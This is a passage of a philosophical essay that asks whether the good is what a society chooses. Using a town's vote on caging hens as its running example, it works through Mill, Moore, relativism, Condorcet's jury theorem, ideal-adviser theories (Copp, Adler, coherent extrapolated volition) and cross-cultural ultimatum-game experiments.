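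A deal like this could end a long quarrel, but it would not make either reform good, and Hanson does not claim that it would. People who thought Sunday closing was a mistake before the deal would still think so afterwards. Hanson calls this way of discussing policy "dealism". It aims only to help people get what they want, and he distinguishes it from the view that giving everyone more of what they want is morally right.

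Bryan Caplan, writing for Econlib (2009), objected to Hanson's earlier principle that it is usually fine to do what you want, to get what you want. Caplan argued that everyone always does what they want, so we cannot use the principle to identify what isn't fine. Deals raise a similar difficulty. If the two groups agreed to drive out a third group that both despised, each would again get more of what it wanted. This would not be an improvement for everyone under Hanson's standard, because the third group would lose. But that answer depends on counting the third group, and a defender of dealism needs a reason independent of the deal to count them.

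### Mill's step from desired to desirable

Mill's *Utilitarianism* (1863) gives the most famous argument from what people want to what is good. Mill thought ultimate ends could not be proved in the ordinary sense. But he argued that, just as the only proof that a thing is visible is that people see it, the only evidence that anything is desirable is that people desire it. He concluded that, since each person desires his own happiness, each person's happiness is a good to that person, and the general happiness is a good to "the aggregate of all persons".

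G. E. Moore attacked Mill's argument in the "Hedonism" chapter of *Principia Ethica* (1903). He pointed out that "visible" means able to be seen, but "desirable" means what people ought to desire, just as "detestable" means what they ought to detest. People also have bad desires, which would be impossible if desiring a thing made it good. Moore noted that Mill himself called some objects of desire better and nobler than others.

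Mill has a good defence against the charge that he deduced what is desirable from what people desire. 1000-Word Philosophy's *John Stuart Mill’s Proof of the Principle of Utility* (2019) notes that he wrote "only proof" about visible things but "sole evidence" about desirable ones, and Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Happiness, desire and will* agrees that he was not attempting such a deduction. If happiness were not desirable, all of humanity would have made the same enormous mistake, which is hard to believe.

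This defence does not support the constitutive claim, though. If desire is evidence that something is good, it can mislead, and it does not make the thing good. The defence also depends on near-unanimity. Almost everybody wants to be happy, but the town is divided over the cages, which 400 residents want to keep, so one side has made a large mistake.

Mill's step from each person to everyone is harder to defend. If each of 1,000 residents likes their own house best, it does not follow that the town likes one house best. Mill later explained that since A's happiness is a good, B's is a good and so on, the sum of these goods must be a good. That is fairly plausible for happiness, because Ruth's happiness and Omar's can both add to the total. It is much less plausible for choices, which can conflict. If Ruth's choice makes the ban good for her and Omar's choice makes the cages good for him,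 we cannot work out what the town should do by adding the two. We need an aggregation rule, and we cannot determine which one just from each choice being good for the person who made it.

### Whether "good" and "chosen" could name one property

Moore's open-question argument also applies to definitions other than Mill's. In *The Subject-Matter of Ethics*, an earlier chapter of the same book, he applied it to a definition he considered unusually plausible, that the good is what we desire to desire. We can still ask whether it is good to desire to desire something, and he argued that when we do, we do not have in mind anything as complicated as whether we desire to desire to desire to desire it. Likewise, residents who wonder whether the town's choice was good are not asking whether the town chose to choose it.

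Moore allowed that everything we desire to desire might be good, but he argued that anyone who can doubt this must have two different notions in mind. A defender of the constitutive claim can accept that the notions differ and still say that being good and being chosen are the same property, just as being water and being H₂O are.

Moore's supporters reply that water is a special case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on Moore describes Derek Parfit's argument that the idea of water already had a gap in it. "Water" meant whatever stuff explained the behaviour of lakes and rivers, and chemists filled the gap by finding that this stuff was H₂O. The idea of goodness seems to have no such gap.

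The defender might say that goodness is whatever property explains why people praise some things and condemn others, and that in the town this property is the town's approval. Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons designed a thought experiment against theories of this type. Applied here, it involves a second town where a different property, say the approval of a council of priests, explains what people praise. "Good" would then refer to different properties in the two towns. If someone in the first town said that cages were good and someone in the second said that they were not, both could be right and they would not be disagreeing, though they seem to be. Moore had made a similar objection in 1912 to the idea that a moral judgment reports what the speaker approves of.

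One reply is that the two speakers disagree about what to do, even if both statements are true, because nobody can follow both. People may also be less inclined than philosophers assume to think that one of the speakers must be wrong. According to the encyclopedia's entry on relativism, people in experiments are more likely to say that only one side of a moral dispute can be correct when both sides share a culture than when their cultures are very different.

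Philosophers still disagree about this argument, and it does not refute the constitutive claim. But a utilitarian could also use the example of water to argue that goodness has turned out to be happiness, so a defender of the constitutive claim still needs a reason to think that goodness has turned out to be what the town chooses.

### Reformers

Earlier, only 400 residents supported the ban and 600 opposed it. A campaigner said then that the cages were wrong. If the town's choice made the cages good, she was mistaken until she had persuaded 101 opponents to change sides, giving the ban a majority.

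She argues that the hens suffer. But if the constitutive claim is true, a voter who wants to know whether the cages are wrong would learn more from a poll than from considering the hens. Suppose all 1,000 residents accept the claim, and each wants to vote for whatever is good. If they all expect the ban to pass, they will all vote for it and so make it good, without thinking about the cages. If they all expect it to fail, their votes against it will make it bad in the same way.

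The defender can avoid this circle by saying that people should vote for what they want, such as cheap eggs or healthier hens, and that the result determines what is good. This would work if people voted only on what they want, but many of the ban's supporters vote for it because they think the cages are wrong. The defender has to say that these people have misunderstood the question they are answering.

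The encyclopedia's entry on relativism gives a better reply. A society's fundamental standards can imply things most of its members have not noticed. If the town's code forbids needless cruelty, it may already forbid the cages, and a single campaigner could be right about this while everyone else is wrong. Before the American Civil War, opponents of slavery could appeal to values other Americans already held. On this account, abolition was progress by the country's own standards.

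Not all reformers can use this defence. If the cheerful man on Dobu had urged his neighbours to trust one another, he would have been challenging something fundamental in their way of life, as Benedict described it, and he would still have been wrong by definition. It can also be unclear which standards are fundamental. Slaveholders appealed to property rights, which Americans valued too, and someone would have to decide which value should take priority. The defence also changes the theory by defining the good as what the society's standards would imply if its members reasoned correctly, rather than what the society actually chooses. This is already a form of idealised choice.

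### Oppressed minorities

Suppose 900 residents vote to stop the other 100, who belong to a minority religion, from owning land. Losing their land would harm the 100, and the constitutive claim implies that they would also be wrong to call the law unjust.

A defender could say that a majority is not the whole society, so society has chosen something only when everyone accepts it. The law would then fail, but so would most other decisions, including repealing the law if it already existed and the 900 wanted to keep it. Unanimity can also be a poor sign of fairness. As critics say of Harman's tacit bargains, people with little power may accept bad terms because resisting would be worse. And if every obligation comes from an agreement, it is hard to explain why anyone should keep agreements, unless they had already agreed to do so.

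Relativists have another reply. Most hold that people do or should judge others by their own standards, not by the standards of those they are judging. An outsider could then condemn the land law by her own society's code. We can condemn the Kwakiutl raid by ours, and the victims' families could presumably condemn it by theirs. So relativism does not oblige anyone to tolerate what other societies do. But this reply doesn't help the 100 unless they count as a society of their own, because their town's code approves of the law.

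The defender can also reply that the objection is circular, since it presupposes that the law is unjust whatever the town thinks. This is true, but it is a weak reply because one may have better reason to believe that some laws are unjust than to believe any argument for relativism. No such argument so far has been strong enough to make most people give up that belief.

### People who belong to several societies

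If the 100 do count as a society, each of them belongs to two societies with opposite verdicts on the law. Most people likewise belong to societies that disagree about something. The encyclopedia's example is a person whose religion and nation have opposite values about abortion.

A defender of relativism could compare this to the law. A contract can be valid in one country and void in another without contradiction, and an abortion could likewise be right relative to a woman's nation and wrong relative to her religion. But she has to decide whether to have one, and these conflicting verdicts do not tell her what to do. If the answer depends on which group matters more to her, then her own choice, and not a society's, makes the act right or wrong. Some philosophers accept that conclusion, called subjectivism, but it gives up what attracts many people to relativism, a moral standard that does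 not depend on one person's opinion.

### Preferences that an arrangement produces

A society's choices also depend on how it has brought people up. In *Adaptive Preferences*, Khader uses the title term, which the philosopher Jon Elster introduced, for cases in which people perpetuate, or content themselves with, their own oppression and deprivation.

Imagine a town that has never allowed women on its council. Its women grew up hearing that politics was not for them, and 80% of them want to keep the rule. A neighbouring town, otherwise much the same, admitted women 50 years ago, and 80% of the women there would hate to go back. The constitutive claim implies that each town has the right rule for itself, provided the men agree. It also implies that a town can make almost any rule good by enforcing it until people approve. This problem is not rare if Benedict was right that most people "quite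 readily take any shape that is presented to them".

The defender can fairly answer that everyone's preferences have causes. The women who want to sit on the council did not choose their upbringing either, nor did the philosophers who worry about adaptive preferences. So showing that an upbringing produced a preference is not enough to discredit it.

Some of these preferences may also express less approval than they seem to. According to *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Khader thinks oppressed people often choose reasonably among the few options they have. A woman who takes badly paid work at home because no employer will hire her prefers the work to having no income, but her choice does not show that she approves of the employers' policy. The defender can say this without first judging the policy unjust, because her choice from a wider set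 of options would show what she thinks of it.

That leaves the women who sincerely want the council to stay closed to them. Khader warns that if we define adaptive preferences as failures of autonomy, we will be especially likely to disregard what deprived people say about their lives. She suggests using a concept of well-being that allows for cultural differences. This seems more respectful, but it requires a view of what makes a life go well that does not come from counting the women's preferences. A defender of the constitutive claim cannot use such a view to overrule the count, so she must either accept the closed council as good or appeal to what the women would choose under better conditions.

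### When a majority is good evidence

The evidential claim avoids most of these objections. If the town's choice is only evidence of what is good, a lone reformer can be right and a majority can do wrong. The strength of that evidence depends on how accurate the voters are and how often they make the same mistakes.

Condorcet's jury theorem gives the most favourable case. Suppose there are *n* voters, where *n* is odd, and each independently has a probability *p* of being right. The chance that the majority is right is the sum of the chances of every result in which more than half of them are right:

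*P* = Σ C(*n*, *k*) *p*ᵏ (1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, for every *k* from (*n* + 1)/2 to *n*

Here C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to pick *k* voters out of *n*. The results for voters slightly better and slightly worse than a coin toss are:

| Accuracy of each voter | Majority of 101 is right | Majority of 1,001 is right |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | about 84% of the time | about 99.9% |
| 45% | about 16% | about 0.1% |

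If each of 101 voters has a 55% chance of being right, about 56 will be right on average, but the number often varies by five or so, which is enough to lose the majority. With 1,001 voters, the average is about 551 and the number typically varies by about 16, so it hardly ever falls below the 501 needed for a majority.

We cannot tell from the size of the majority which row of the table applies. A vote of 600 to 400 for the ban is equally likely whether the ban is right and each voter is 60% accurate or the ban is wrong and each voter is 40% accurate. To distinguish these cases, we would have to check some of the voters' moral judgments against the correct answers.

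We should also be suspicious of how much the theorem seems to prove, because it can imply far more certainty than any local referendum could justify. Suppose we start with no idea whether the ban is right, and we know that each voter has an independent 55% chance of being right. After a vote of 600 to 400 for the ban, the odds that it is right would be (0.55 ÷ 0.45)²⁰⁰ to 1, or more than 100 quadrillion to one.

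The mistake is to assume that the votes are independent. A secret ballot stops residents from copying one another's votes, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains that their votes can still have common causes, such as the same evidence or the same concepts. Suppose that on three questions in four the shared evidence is sound and each voter is right 60% of the time. On the fourth it is misleading, and each voter is right only 40% of the time. Each voter is then right 55% of the time overall, but a majority of 101 is right about 74% of the time, and a majority of 1,001 about 75%. Adding a million more voters would not help, because the majority would almost certainly be wrong whenever the evidence was misleading.

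Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) say that real voters "notoriously" violate the independence assumption. They proved a similar theorem in which large crowds are fallible but better than small groups. This is a more believable defence of majorities than Condorcet's, and it gives a town some reason to consult all its residents instead of a committee of five.

Upbringing is an obvious common cause of shared moral views within a society. Benedict thought that most people in any society accept its customs because they are easily moulded, not because the society has discovered something about how to live. If so, agreement within one society is weak evidence that its customs are good. Agreement between societies with little contact would be stronger evidence, though their members' shared evolutionary history could also be a common cause.

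The theorem requires a correct answer that does not depend on the vote. A criminal trial has one, because the defendant either did it or did not. Much of the dispute over cages is also factual, including how much the hens suffer and how far a ban would raise prices. Whether cheap eggs justify the suffering is a question of values. It may have a correct answer, but philosophers disagree about whether values can be correct, and we have no agreed answers against which to measure the residents' accuracy.

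A town might therefore want to separate the two kinds of question. Overcoming Bias describes Hanson's proposal for "futarchy", in which a community would choose an explicit measure of the outcomes it wants and use betting markets to find policies that would achieve them. Even if the markets predicted very accurately whether a ban would reduce suffering, they would give no evidence about whether the community had chosen the right measure.

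### Legitimate decisions and right ones

Someone who doubts that majorities are good judges of morality can still accept the procedural claim. A farmer who voted to keep the cages can believe that the ban is a mistake but that the town was entitled to pass it. He can obey it while campaigning to repeal it. If the town's choice made the ban good, his reason for campaigning would be false.

A decision can also be right without being legitimate. Suppose 550 residents vote against the ban and 450 vote for it, but the clerk hides 150 of the ballots against it and announces that it has passed by 450 to 400. If the cages are wrong, the town now has the right policy. The 550 still have a serious complaint about the false count, regardless of what anyone thinks about the cages.

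The main reason for the procedural claim is still that people should have a say in decisions that affect them. Baum mentions another motive, which is that some people would rather pass ethical questions on to society than struggle with them. He is writing about the designers of AI systems, but a council could do the same. Avoiding ethical questions is a poor reason to hold a vote, because organising one already involves ethical decisions.

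The procedural claim probably needs limits. Even if the 900 residents passed their land law in a perfectly conducted vote, with the 100 free to speak and vote against it, most people would deny that the town was entitled to pass it. Cowen, for example, treats some human rights as absolute constraints on policy. A defender of the claim could protect such rights in a constitution, but if the constitution gets its authority only from an earlier vote, it is unclear why that vote should bind a majority that now disagrees with it.

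The town also only partly follows the principle that those affected by a decision should have a say in it. The cages affect the hens more than anyone, and the hens had no say in any of these votes. Perhaps only beings who can take part in a decision have a claim to a fair procedure, in which case the town does not treat the hens unfairly by leaving them out of the vote. Even then, it could still treat them badly by what it decides.

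For the same reason, the procedural claim doesn't help a voter decide how to vote. She can know that either result will be legitimate and still not know whether to support the ban. To decide, she has to think about the hens, the farmers and the families who need cheap eggs.

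## Whether the good is what a society would choose under better conditions

A resident who can't decide how to vote on the cages could follow Jean-Jacques Rousseau's advice in *The Social Contract* (1762) and ask whether the proposal agrees with the general will. Rousseau distinguished the general will, which aims at the common interest, from the will of all, which is the sum of what people want for themselves. He thought that someone who loses the vote learns that he was mistaken about what the general will was.

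Suppose 900 residents of a town vote to stop a religious minority of 100 from owning land. The will of all supports the law, at least by a count of votes, but the general will presumably does not, because it has to serve the interests of all 1,000 residents. Rousseau held that the general will is always right but that people can be deceived about it. A theory that defines the good by the general will can therefore condemn the law even though the town voted for it.

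Rousseau said less about how to find the general will. He thought citizens should be well informed and avoid forming factions, so that their private interests cancel out when they vote. Later philosophers tried to describe the right conditions more exactly. Many imagined people with better information or judgment than ours, and said that a thing is good or right because these people would approve of it. These are called ideal-observer or ideal-adviser theories.

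### What different theories idealise

Adler (2016), in *Aggregating Moral Preferences*, describes four influential versions:

- Roderick Firth held that an action is right if any ideal observer would approve of it. This observer is otherwise a normal person, but knows every non-moral fact, has unlimited powers of imagination, and is disinterested, dispassionate and consistent. Firth idealises both knowledge and temperament.
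- Peter Railton suggested that an action is wrong if people in general would disapprove of allowing it in their basic scheme of cooperation. They would have full information and consider the well-being of everyone affected without partiality, so Railton idealises what people know and the standpoint they judge from.
- Richard Brandt suggested that an action is wrong if it breaks any moral code that all fully rational people would support for a society in which they expected to spend their lives. Their desires have survived "cognitive psychotherapy", which means repeatedly and vividly confronting the relevant facts. Brandt idealises desires, and his definition does not require anyone to be impartial.
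- Michael Smith held that there is a reason to do something if all fully rational people would want it done in those circumstances. They have all the relevant true beliefs and no false ones, and their desires fit together. Smith idealises beliefs and the coherence of desires, and treats moral reasons as one kind of reason.

According to Adler, these theories are attractive partly because they explain why people can be wrong about what is good and why thinking something is good tends to motivate them. A resident can easily be wrong about what she would want if she knew more. But if she believes she would oppose the cages after thinking calmly with all the facts, that belief will probably make her more inclined to oppose them now.

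None of the four theories defines the good by what one society would choose. Firth's observers need not belong to any society or even exist, and Railton's "we" includes people in general. As Adler notes, one could limit the advisers to members of one society, which would make morality relative to that society. David Copp also makes morality relative to societies, but he bases it on what a society needs, not on what its members would approve of.

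### Copp's society-centred theory

In *Is Society-Centered Moral Theory a Contemporary Version of Natural Law Theory?*, Copp begins from the idea that people who live together need a common moral code to get along, cope with shared difficulties and cooperate to meet their needs, and that some codes would work better than others. In his original theory, a moral code is justified for a society if and only if the society would be rational to choose it over any other code.

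Copp gets from codes to moral truths by distinguishing standards from propositions. The standard "Do not torture anyone" is, like any command, neither true nor false. The proposition "Torture is wrong" is true if the justified code includes that standard. Similarly, it is impolite to wear a hat indoors if there is a rule of etiquette against it and following such rules makes people's dealings with one another more pleasant.

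A town cannot literally deliberate over moral codes and choose one, but Copp only needs the choice to be hypothetical. Whether choosing a code would be rational depends on how well the code would serve the society's needs and values. These values are long-standing features of its culture, not its members' passing wishes. Copp leaves out the society's moral values, presumably because values drawn from an existing code could otherwise be used to justify that code. He also argues that a society must enable its members to meet their needs in order to meet its own. He thinks all societies have the same needs, so it would generally be rational for societies in similar circumstances to choose similar codes.

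Suppose the town compares a code that requires people to keep promises only to relatives with one that requires them to keep promises to everyone. Under the first, Ruth and Omar could not rely on each other to disinfect their farms, and bird disease would keep spreading from one to the other. The second code would serve the town better, so breaking a promise to a neighbour is wrong there, whatever the residents think.

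On this theory, a whole society can therefore be wrong about morality. Copp's example is a society whose members firmly believe that birth control is wrong, although a code permitting it would serve the society's needs better. Birth control would then be permissible there, even if nobody was likely to accept this for a long time. Similarly, the cheerful, helpful man on Dobu would have been right about what morality required, and his neighbours wrong, if trusting one another would have served the islanders' needs better than constant suspicion.

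Copp counts this theory as a form of moral realism. In *Morality in a Natural World*, he explains that a realist thinks some things really are wrong, that people who call them wrong are expressing a belief, and that wrongness is as real as any other property. In his theory, facts about what a society needs make moral beliefs true or false, and researchers could in principle investigate those facts. Copp (2012) adds in *Varieties of Moral Naturalism* that realists can accept that people have been morally obtuse for whole periods of history.

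Copp is a relativist, because in his theory an action is wrong only relative to some society. He compares wrongness to weight, which depends on a gravitational field, so the same object weighs less on Mars than on Earth. The comparison shows that a relative fact can still be a fact. But it is harder to tell which society's code applies to a person than which planet an object is on, because a resident of a town also belongs to a nation and perhaps a church. Copp (2010) acknowledges in *The Concept of a Society* that philosophers lack an adequate account of what a society is.

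### How much choosing remains in Copp's theory

David Braybrooke sees Copp's theory as a modern relative of Thomas Aquinas's natural law, and suggested that the choice in it is a vestige of God's choice of the moral law. Copp replies that nobody has to choose anything, and that the standards of rational choice alone determine the result.

The version Copp now prefers does not involve even a hypothetical choice. A code is justified if having it would enable the society to meet its needs and further its non-moral values better than any other code would. The original version, like Gauthier's theory of bargaining, explained morality by what it would be rational to choose, so Copp had to justify the standard of rationality, and then perhaps whatever justified that standard. The new version avoids this regress.

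This seems an improvement, but it takes the theory far from the constitutive claim. If the code that meets the town's needs is justified whether or not the town would choose it, then it is justified because it meets those needs. The town's actual choices matter only as evidence of what it needs, or because a code that people could never bring themselves to follow would not meet anyone's needs.

### A society that injustice serves

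Suppose the 900 could force the 100 to work unpaid in a quarry, and the stone paid for the town's hospital. Copp's theory would permit this if a code that allowed it served the town's needs better than any other code. He has good reasons to expect that no such code would. The 100 are members of the town, so the town fails to meet its own needs if it stops them from meeting theirs. They would also resist, and the town would have to spend money on guards and live with the fear of revolt.

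These reasons are weaker if the labourers are prisoners from another society and too few to be dangerous. A code that permitted forced labour might then serve the town best, in which case the labour would not be wrong relative to the town. Anton Leist accused the theory of having "nasty" implications, and this seems to be one. In *For Society* (1997), he concludes that moral philosophy should not put society at its centre.

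Copp (1998), in *Morality and Society*, replies with an idea he calls "moral necessity". He accepts that moral truths could in some sense have been different, but argues that they are most likely morally necessary. He also argues that some moral standards could be universal even though his theory is relativist. Copp (1997), in *Does Moral Theory Need the Concept of Society?*, also argues that the theory allows some actions to be wrong without qualification, and outsiders and animals to have moral status that does not derive from anyone else's.

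Copp may well be right that no real society is best served by slavery, but most people do not think slavery's wrongness depends on this. If a historian showed that forced labour had met some ancient city's needs better than any alternative, this would probably lower our opinion of the city's arrangements without improving our opinion of slavery.

The hens are in a similar position to the prisoners. A code could require people to protect hens for the hens' own sake, and such a code might benefit the town, perhaps because children who learn to be gentle with animals become gentler with people. But if a code that left hens out served the town slightly better, the cages would be acceptable however much the hens suffered.

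### When ideal advisers disagree

Copp judges codes by how well they serve a society as a whole, so he does not have to combine anybody's rankings. A theory with several ideal advisers has to combine their rankings unless they all agree. With full information, the residents might agree about how much hens suffer but still disagree about how much suffering cheap food can justify.

Smith argues that fully rational people would agree about what to want, because a desire is rationally justified only if other people could see its justification as good. If two people have the same information and reason equally well but want different things, neither can justify her desire to the other, so at least one of them is not fully rational.

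Adler replies that this works only if people are not allowed to appeal to their own values when they justify a desire. His example is Sarah, who ignores her own position in society and still prefers much higher income taxes, because equality fits the deepest values that she and her parents have always held. Someone with different values could have the same facts and make no mistake in reasoning. Many philosophers since David Hume, and most economists, think that rationality requires only that a person's preferences be consistent, which Sarah's could easily be.

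Smith concludes that if rational people would not converge, there are no moral facts. That seems too drastic, as Adler says, since people see moral disagreement all around them and still think some things are wrong.

Adler then asks what the moral facts would be if the advisers could have any combination of transitive rankings. He uses conditions close to Arrow's, but allows both the advisers and the final ranking to leave some options unranked. He also requires that the rule treat all advisers alike, and that one option be at least as good as another if every adviser ranks it at least as high. He proves that, with three or more options, the only possible rule is that one option is at least as good as another if and only if every adviser ranks it at least as high. If two advisers disagree about which of two options is better, neither is better and they are not equally good either.

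For example, suppose three ideal advisers rank the town's options as follows:

| | Adviser 1 | Adviser 2 | Adviser 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best | ban | larger cages | larger cages |
| Middle | larger cages | ban | no change |
| Worst | no change | no change | ban |

All three prefer larger cages to no change, so under Adler's unanimity rule larger cages are better. But they disagree about whether the ban is better than larger cages and whether it is better than no change, so the ban is neither better nor worse than either option.

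Majority voting would put larger cages first, the ban second and no change last, which looks sensible given the table, but the same rule has to work for other rankings too. If two of the three advisers could decide one pair of options, Adler's conditions imply that any two could decide any pair, for much the same reason that a group able to decide one pair can decide every pair in Arrow's proof. But the advisers' rankings could form a cycle like Condorcet's, with two preferring the ban to larger cages, two preferring larger cages to no change, and two preferring no change to the ban, so two advisers cannot be enough.

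The rule leaves even more options unranked when there are more advisers. If all 1,000 residents became ideal advisers and 999 favoured the ban, it would not count as better than doing nothing, because one adviser opposed it. If each adviser independently had a 99% chance of favouring the ban, the chance that all 1,000 would favour it would be about 1 in 23,000.

The unanimity rule still ranks options clearly when they are different enough. Adler imagines three options that are identical except that people torture no babies, 10 babies or 100,000 babies. It is hard to believe any ideal adviser would prefer more torture, so the rule ranks the options with less torture higher, as we would expect. He contrasts this with a choice between injuring people, taking away much of their liberty and causing them pain. Thoughtful people already disagree about how to rank these harms.

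One might therefore use majority voting wherever the advisers' possible rankings are similar enough to avoid cycles. Adler rules this out by requiring that the same pattern of rankings always produce the same moral ranking, whatever the options are. If the advisers could disagree in every possible way about injury, liberty and pain, the unanimity rule must apply to those three options, and therefore to every other set of three. Adler's condition is plausible if the advisers' rankings alone determine what is good, because any other difference between sets of options would then be irrelevant.

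### Ways around the unanimity rule

The advisers could agree more often if we chose them differently. A relativist could count only communities whose members would all share a moral code after reflection. But the town might not be such a community, and its minorities might then have to count as separate societies. One could also include only human beings and hope to show that human nature leads them all to the same conclusions, but nobody has the evidence needed to show this.

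One could also count how strongly the advisers prefer one option to another. Adler doubts that moral preferences have a strength that could help determine what is good. He imagines Phyllis, who believes in animal rights, and Francine, who is sceptical of them, and says it would be weird to claim that regulating factory farms would leave Phyllis more morally satisfied than Francine.

People often say that one wrong is much worse than another, so that comparison is less weird than it sounds. An adviser could think that caging hens is slightly worse than raising food prices, or a hundred times worse. Comparing her judgment with another adviser's is harder, because someone would have to put both on a common scale.

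Adler also considers dropping independence and using a rule such as the Borda count. He finds independence intuitive for moral comparisons. If a government is comparing a policy that makes people happier with one that gives them more freedom, it would be odd for the answer to depend on whether it was also considering a public health policy. But he allows that we might reasonably give up independence if keeping it leaves so many options unranked.

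A defender of the constitutive claim could also accept the gaps. She could then say that the land law is wrong if every ideal adviser would reject it, and that there is no fact about which adviser is right about the ban. This position is consistent, but it does not help the residents who hoped to decide what to do about the hens by working out what a better-informed version of their town would choose.

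### Why idealise at all?

In 2005 the philosopher David Enoch asked why anyone who thinks our responses determine what is good should care about idealised responses instead of actual ones. We prefer a working clock to a broken one because the broken one is likely to be wrong. If the time were simply whatever the town's clocks showed, we would not have that reason. Likewise, it makes sense to consult informed and impartial advisers if they are more likely to recognise what is good. But a defender of the constitutive claim cannot give this reason, because she thinks nothing is good before the advisers choose it.

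She could say that idealising gives better results, since actual votes can produce things like the land law. But to know they are better, she must already be able to tell that the land law is wrong. She would then be adjusting the conditions until the advisers agreed with judgments she had reached without them.

A more promising reply is that people choose things as they believe them to be. A resident who votes to keep the cages because she thinks the hens can spread their wings in them has not really chosen the cages the town has. Giving her the facts lets her respond to the actual options, and we can see why that matters without assuming that anything is good independently of her choice. This explains why we should correct factual mistakes, but not why the advisers should be impartial, since a farm owner who votes to protect his income may know exactly what he is voting for.

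Adler draws on commonplace ideas about morality to require that advisers be rational, well informed and impartial. On this view, the farm owner's vote shows what he wants but does not reveal a moral preference, because moral preferences must be impartial. Critics object that "impartial" and "rational" are normative words, so a theory that uses them has not explained morality in non-normative terms. Adler replies that these words could refer to ordinary psychological states, which philosophers and psychologists could identify by studying what people mean by the words and how their minds work.

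That is a reasonable reply to the charge of circularity, but people who understand the word "impartial" can still disagree about what it requires. Suppose the cages make each of the town's 1,000 adults better off by 10 points and each of its 40,000 hens worse off by 1 point. An adviser who counts only the effects on people finds a gain of 10,000 points and accepts the cages, while one who also counts the hens finds a net loss of 30,000 and rejects them. Psychologists could describe both advisers' states of mind in detail without learning which adviser was impartial. A definition that includes "everyone affected", as Railton's does, may already settle whether the hens count.

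### Choosing how people should reflect

Even if everyone agreed on the ideal conditions, somebody would have to choose a process of reflection. Baum makes this point about coherent extrapolated volition, which Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed in 2004 as a goal for an AI system powerful enough to take over the world. The system would work out what people would want if they could think as well as it does, combine the results and act on them, rather than follow a moral theory given to it by its designers. Supporters hope that this would remove contradictions within each person's preferences by bringing them to reflective equilibrium.

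Baum replies that before the system could begin, the designers would have to decide whether people in this imagined reflection think alone or in groups, how long they reflect, and how to handle any contradictions that remain. Yudkowsky wanted to know what people would think if they "had grown up farther together", because he expected living together to make them nicer. Baum is less confident, since groups often suppress dissent and favour their own members, and much of the best moral philosophy has come from people who worked mostly alone.

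These decisions could easily change the result. Given the same facts, Anna might reject small cages for both dogs and hens after reflecting alone, but decide she had been sentimental about dogs after talking with egg farmers.

More reflection may not lead to better views either. Baum's example is the philosopher David Benatar, who argues that bringing people into existence is bad when it harms them but not good when it benefits them. Benatar concludes that having children is wrong, which implies that humanity should die out. Baum assumes Benatar did not want this before he began studying the question, and thinks Benatar's earlier, common-sense view was probably better.

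Benatar could answer that he has discovered a mistake in common sense, and Baum's example does not show that he is wrong. But it does show why we cannot assume that reflection improves people's values. To decide whether Benatar's values got better or worse, we need a standard that does not come from the process he went through.

Yudkowsky also considered what to do if people still disagreed after reflecting. He suggested that a weak and muddled preference held by 60% of humanity might give way to a strong and clear one held by 10%. If the system added up the strength of everyone's preferences, the smaller group's preference would have to be more than six times as strong on average to prevail. Adler's unanimity rule would instead leave the two options unranked. So the designers would have to choose an aggregation rule as well as a process of reflection.

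If the idealised people chose the process themselves, their choice might depend on the process that had already produced them. Counting only what people would choose after every reasonable form of reflection would probably leave the question of the cages undecided and require a standard for what is reasonable, as would the appeal to every reasonable voting rule.

However, supporters of coherent extrapolated volition do not have to accept the constitutive claim. Yudkowsky argued that programmers do not deserve a larger vote than anyone else, which is a reason to think the method is fair, whether or not its results are right. Others might use it because they expect careful reflection to bring people closer to a good that does not depend on them. Unlike defenders of the constitutive claim, people with either view can treat the choice of process as a practical problem and look for a fairer or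 more reliable one.

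## Whether measuring ethical behaviour explains where ethics comes from

Researchers have used games, field experiments and surveys to observe how people behave in dozens of societies, whereas nobody can observe what a town would choose under ideal conditions. If the results explained where ethics comes from, they might also show what is good without anyone having to pick an aggregation rule or a process of reflection.

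A team of researchers visiting the town could ask four different questions about its hens:

- What do people do? In the shop's records, 700 of them buy eggs from caged hens.
- What do they approve of? In a ballot, 600 of them support a ban.
- What caused these patterns? Perhaps the town grew up around its egg farms, or perhaps neighbours copy one another.
- Are the patterns justified?

The team can use records and ballots to answer the questions about conduct and approval, at least roughly. To find causes, they would have to compare the town with others, or change something and watch what happened. But even if they traced every resident's opinion to its source, the residents could still ask whether the cages are wrong.

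### Bargaining games in 15 societies

Economists often study selfishness by having people play games for real money. In the ultimatum game, one player, the proposer, offers to divide a sum in a certain way, and the other, the responder, accepts or rejects the offer. If the responder rejects it, neither player gets anything. If both players cared only about money, the proposer would offer almost nothing and the responder would accept. University students typically offer 40% to 45% of the sum, and reject offers of 20% about half the time.

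To find out whether people outside universities behave in the same way, Henrich, Boyd and colleagues (2005), in *“Economic man” in cross-cultural perspective*, had 564 pairs play the game in 15 small-scale societies of foragers, herders and farmers. The players were anonymous to each other, played once, and divided the local equivalent of at least a day's wages. Average offers ranged from 25% among the Quichua of Ecuador to 57% among the whale hunters of Lamalera in Indonesia. Responses varied just as much:

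| Society | Average offer | Offers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Aché (Paraguay) | 48% | 0 of 51 |
| Au (Papua New Guinea) | 43% | 8 of 30 |
| Tsimane (Bolivia) | 37% | 0 of 70 |
| Hadza (Tanzania) | 33% | 13 of 55 |
| Machiguenga (Peru) | 26% | 1 of 21 |

No society behaved as the selfish model implies. But a large offer can be prudent rather than generous. A student who offers $20 out of $100, with a 50% chance of rejection, keeps $40 on average. She would keep $50 by offering an even split that the other player is sure to accept. Nobody among the Tsimane rejected an offer, so they could have offered much less, but they may not have known that.

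The dictator game avoids this difficulty because the other player cannot refuse. Average gifts were still 20% among the Hadza, 31% among the Orma of Kenya and 32% among the Tsimane.

The same offer can also mean different things in different places. The Au and their neighbours the Gnau sometimes offered more than half and sometimes rejected such offers. In their villages, accepting a large gift puts a person in debt to the giver, who may later demand repayment in an inconvenient form. When the Orma played a game in which people contribute to a common fund, they recognised it as a *harambee*, a community collection for a school or a road, and gave 58% on average. Henrich and colleagues' experiments therefore measured local customs as well as how much people care about strangers.

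Offers were higher in societies where people's livelihoods depended more on cooperating outside the family, and in societies with more trade and larger, more complex communities. Together, these measures accounted for 47% of the variation in average offers. The pattern is strong but rests on 15 societies, two of which supplied only ten pairs each. The researchers also ranked the societies partly by standing in a line and swapping places until everyone agreed on the order. They acknowledge they cannot tell whether trade makes people offer more, or whether people who offer more find it easier to trade.

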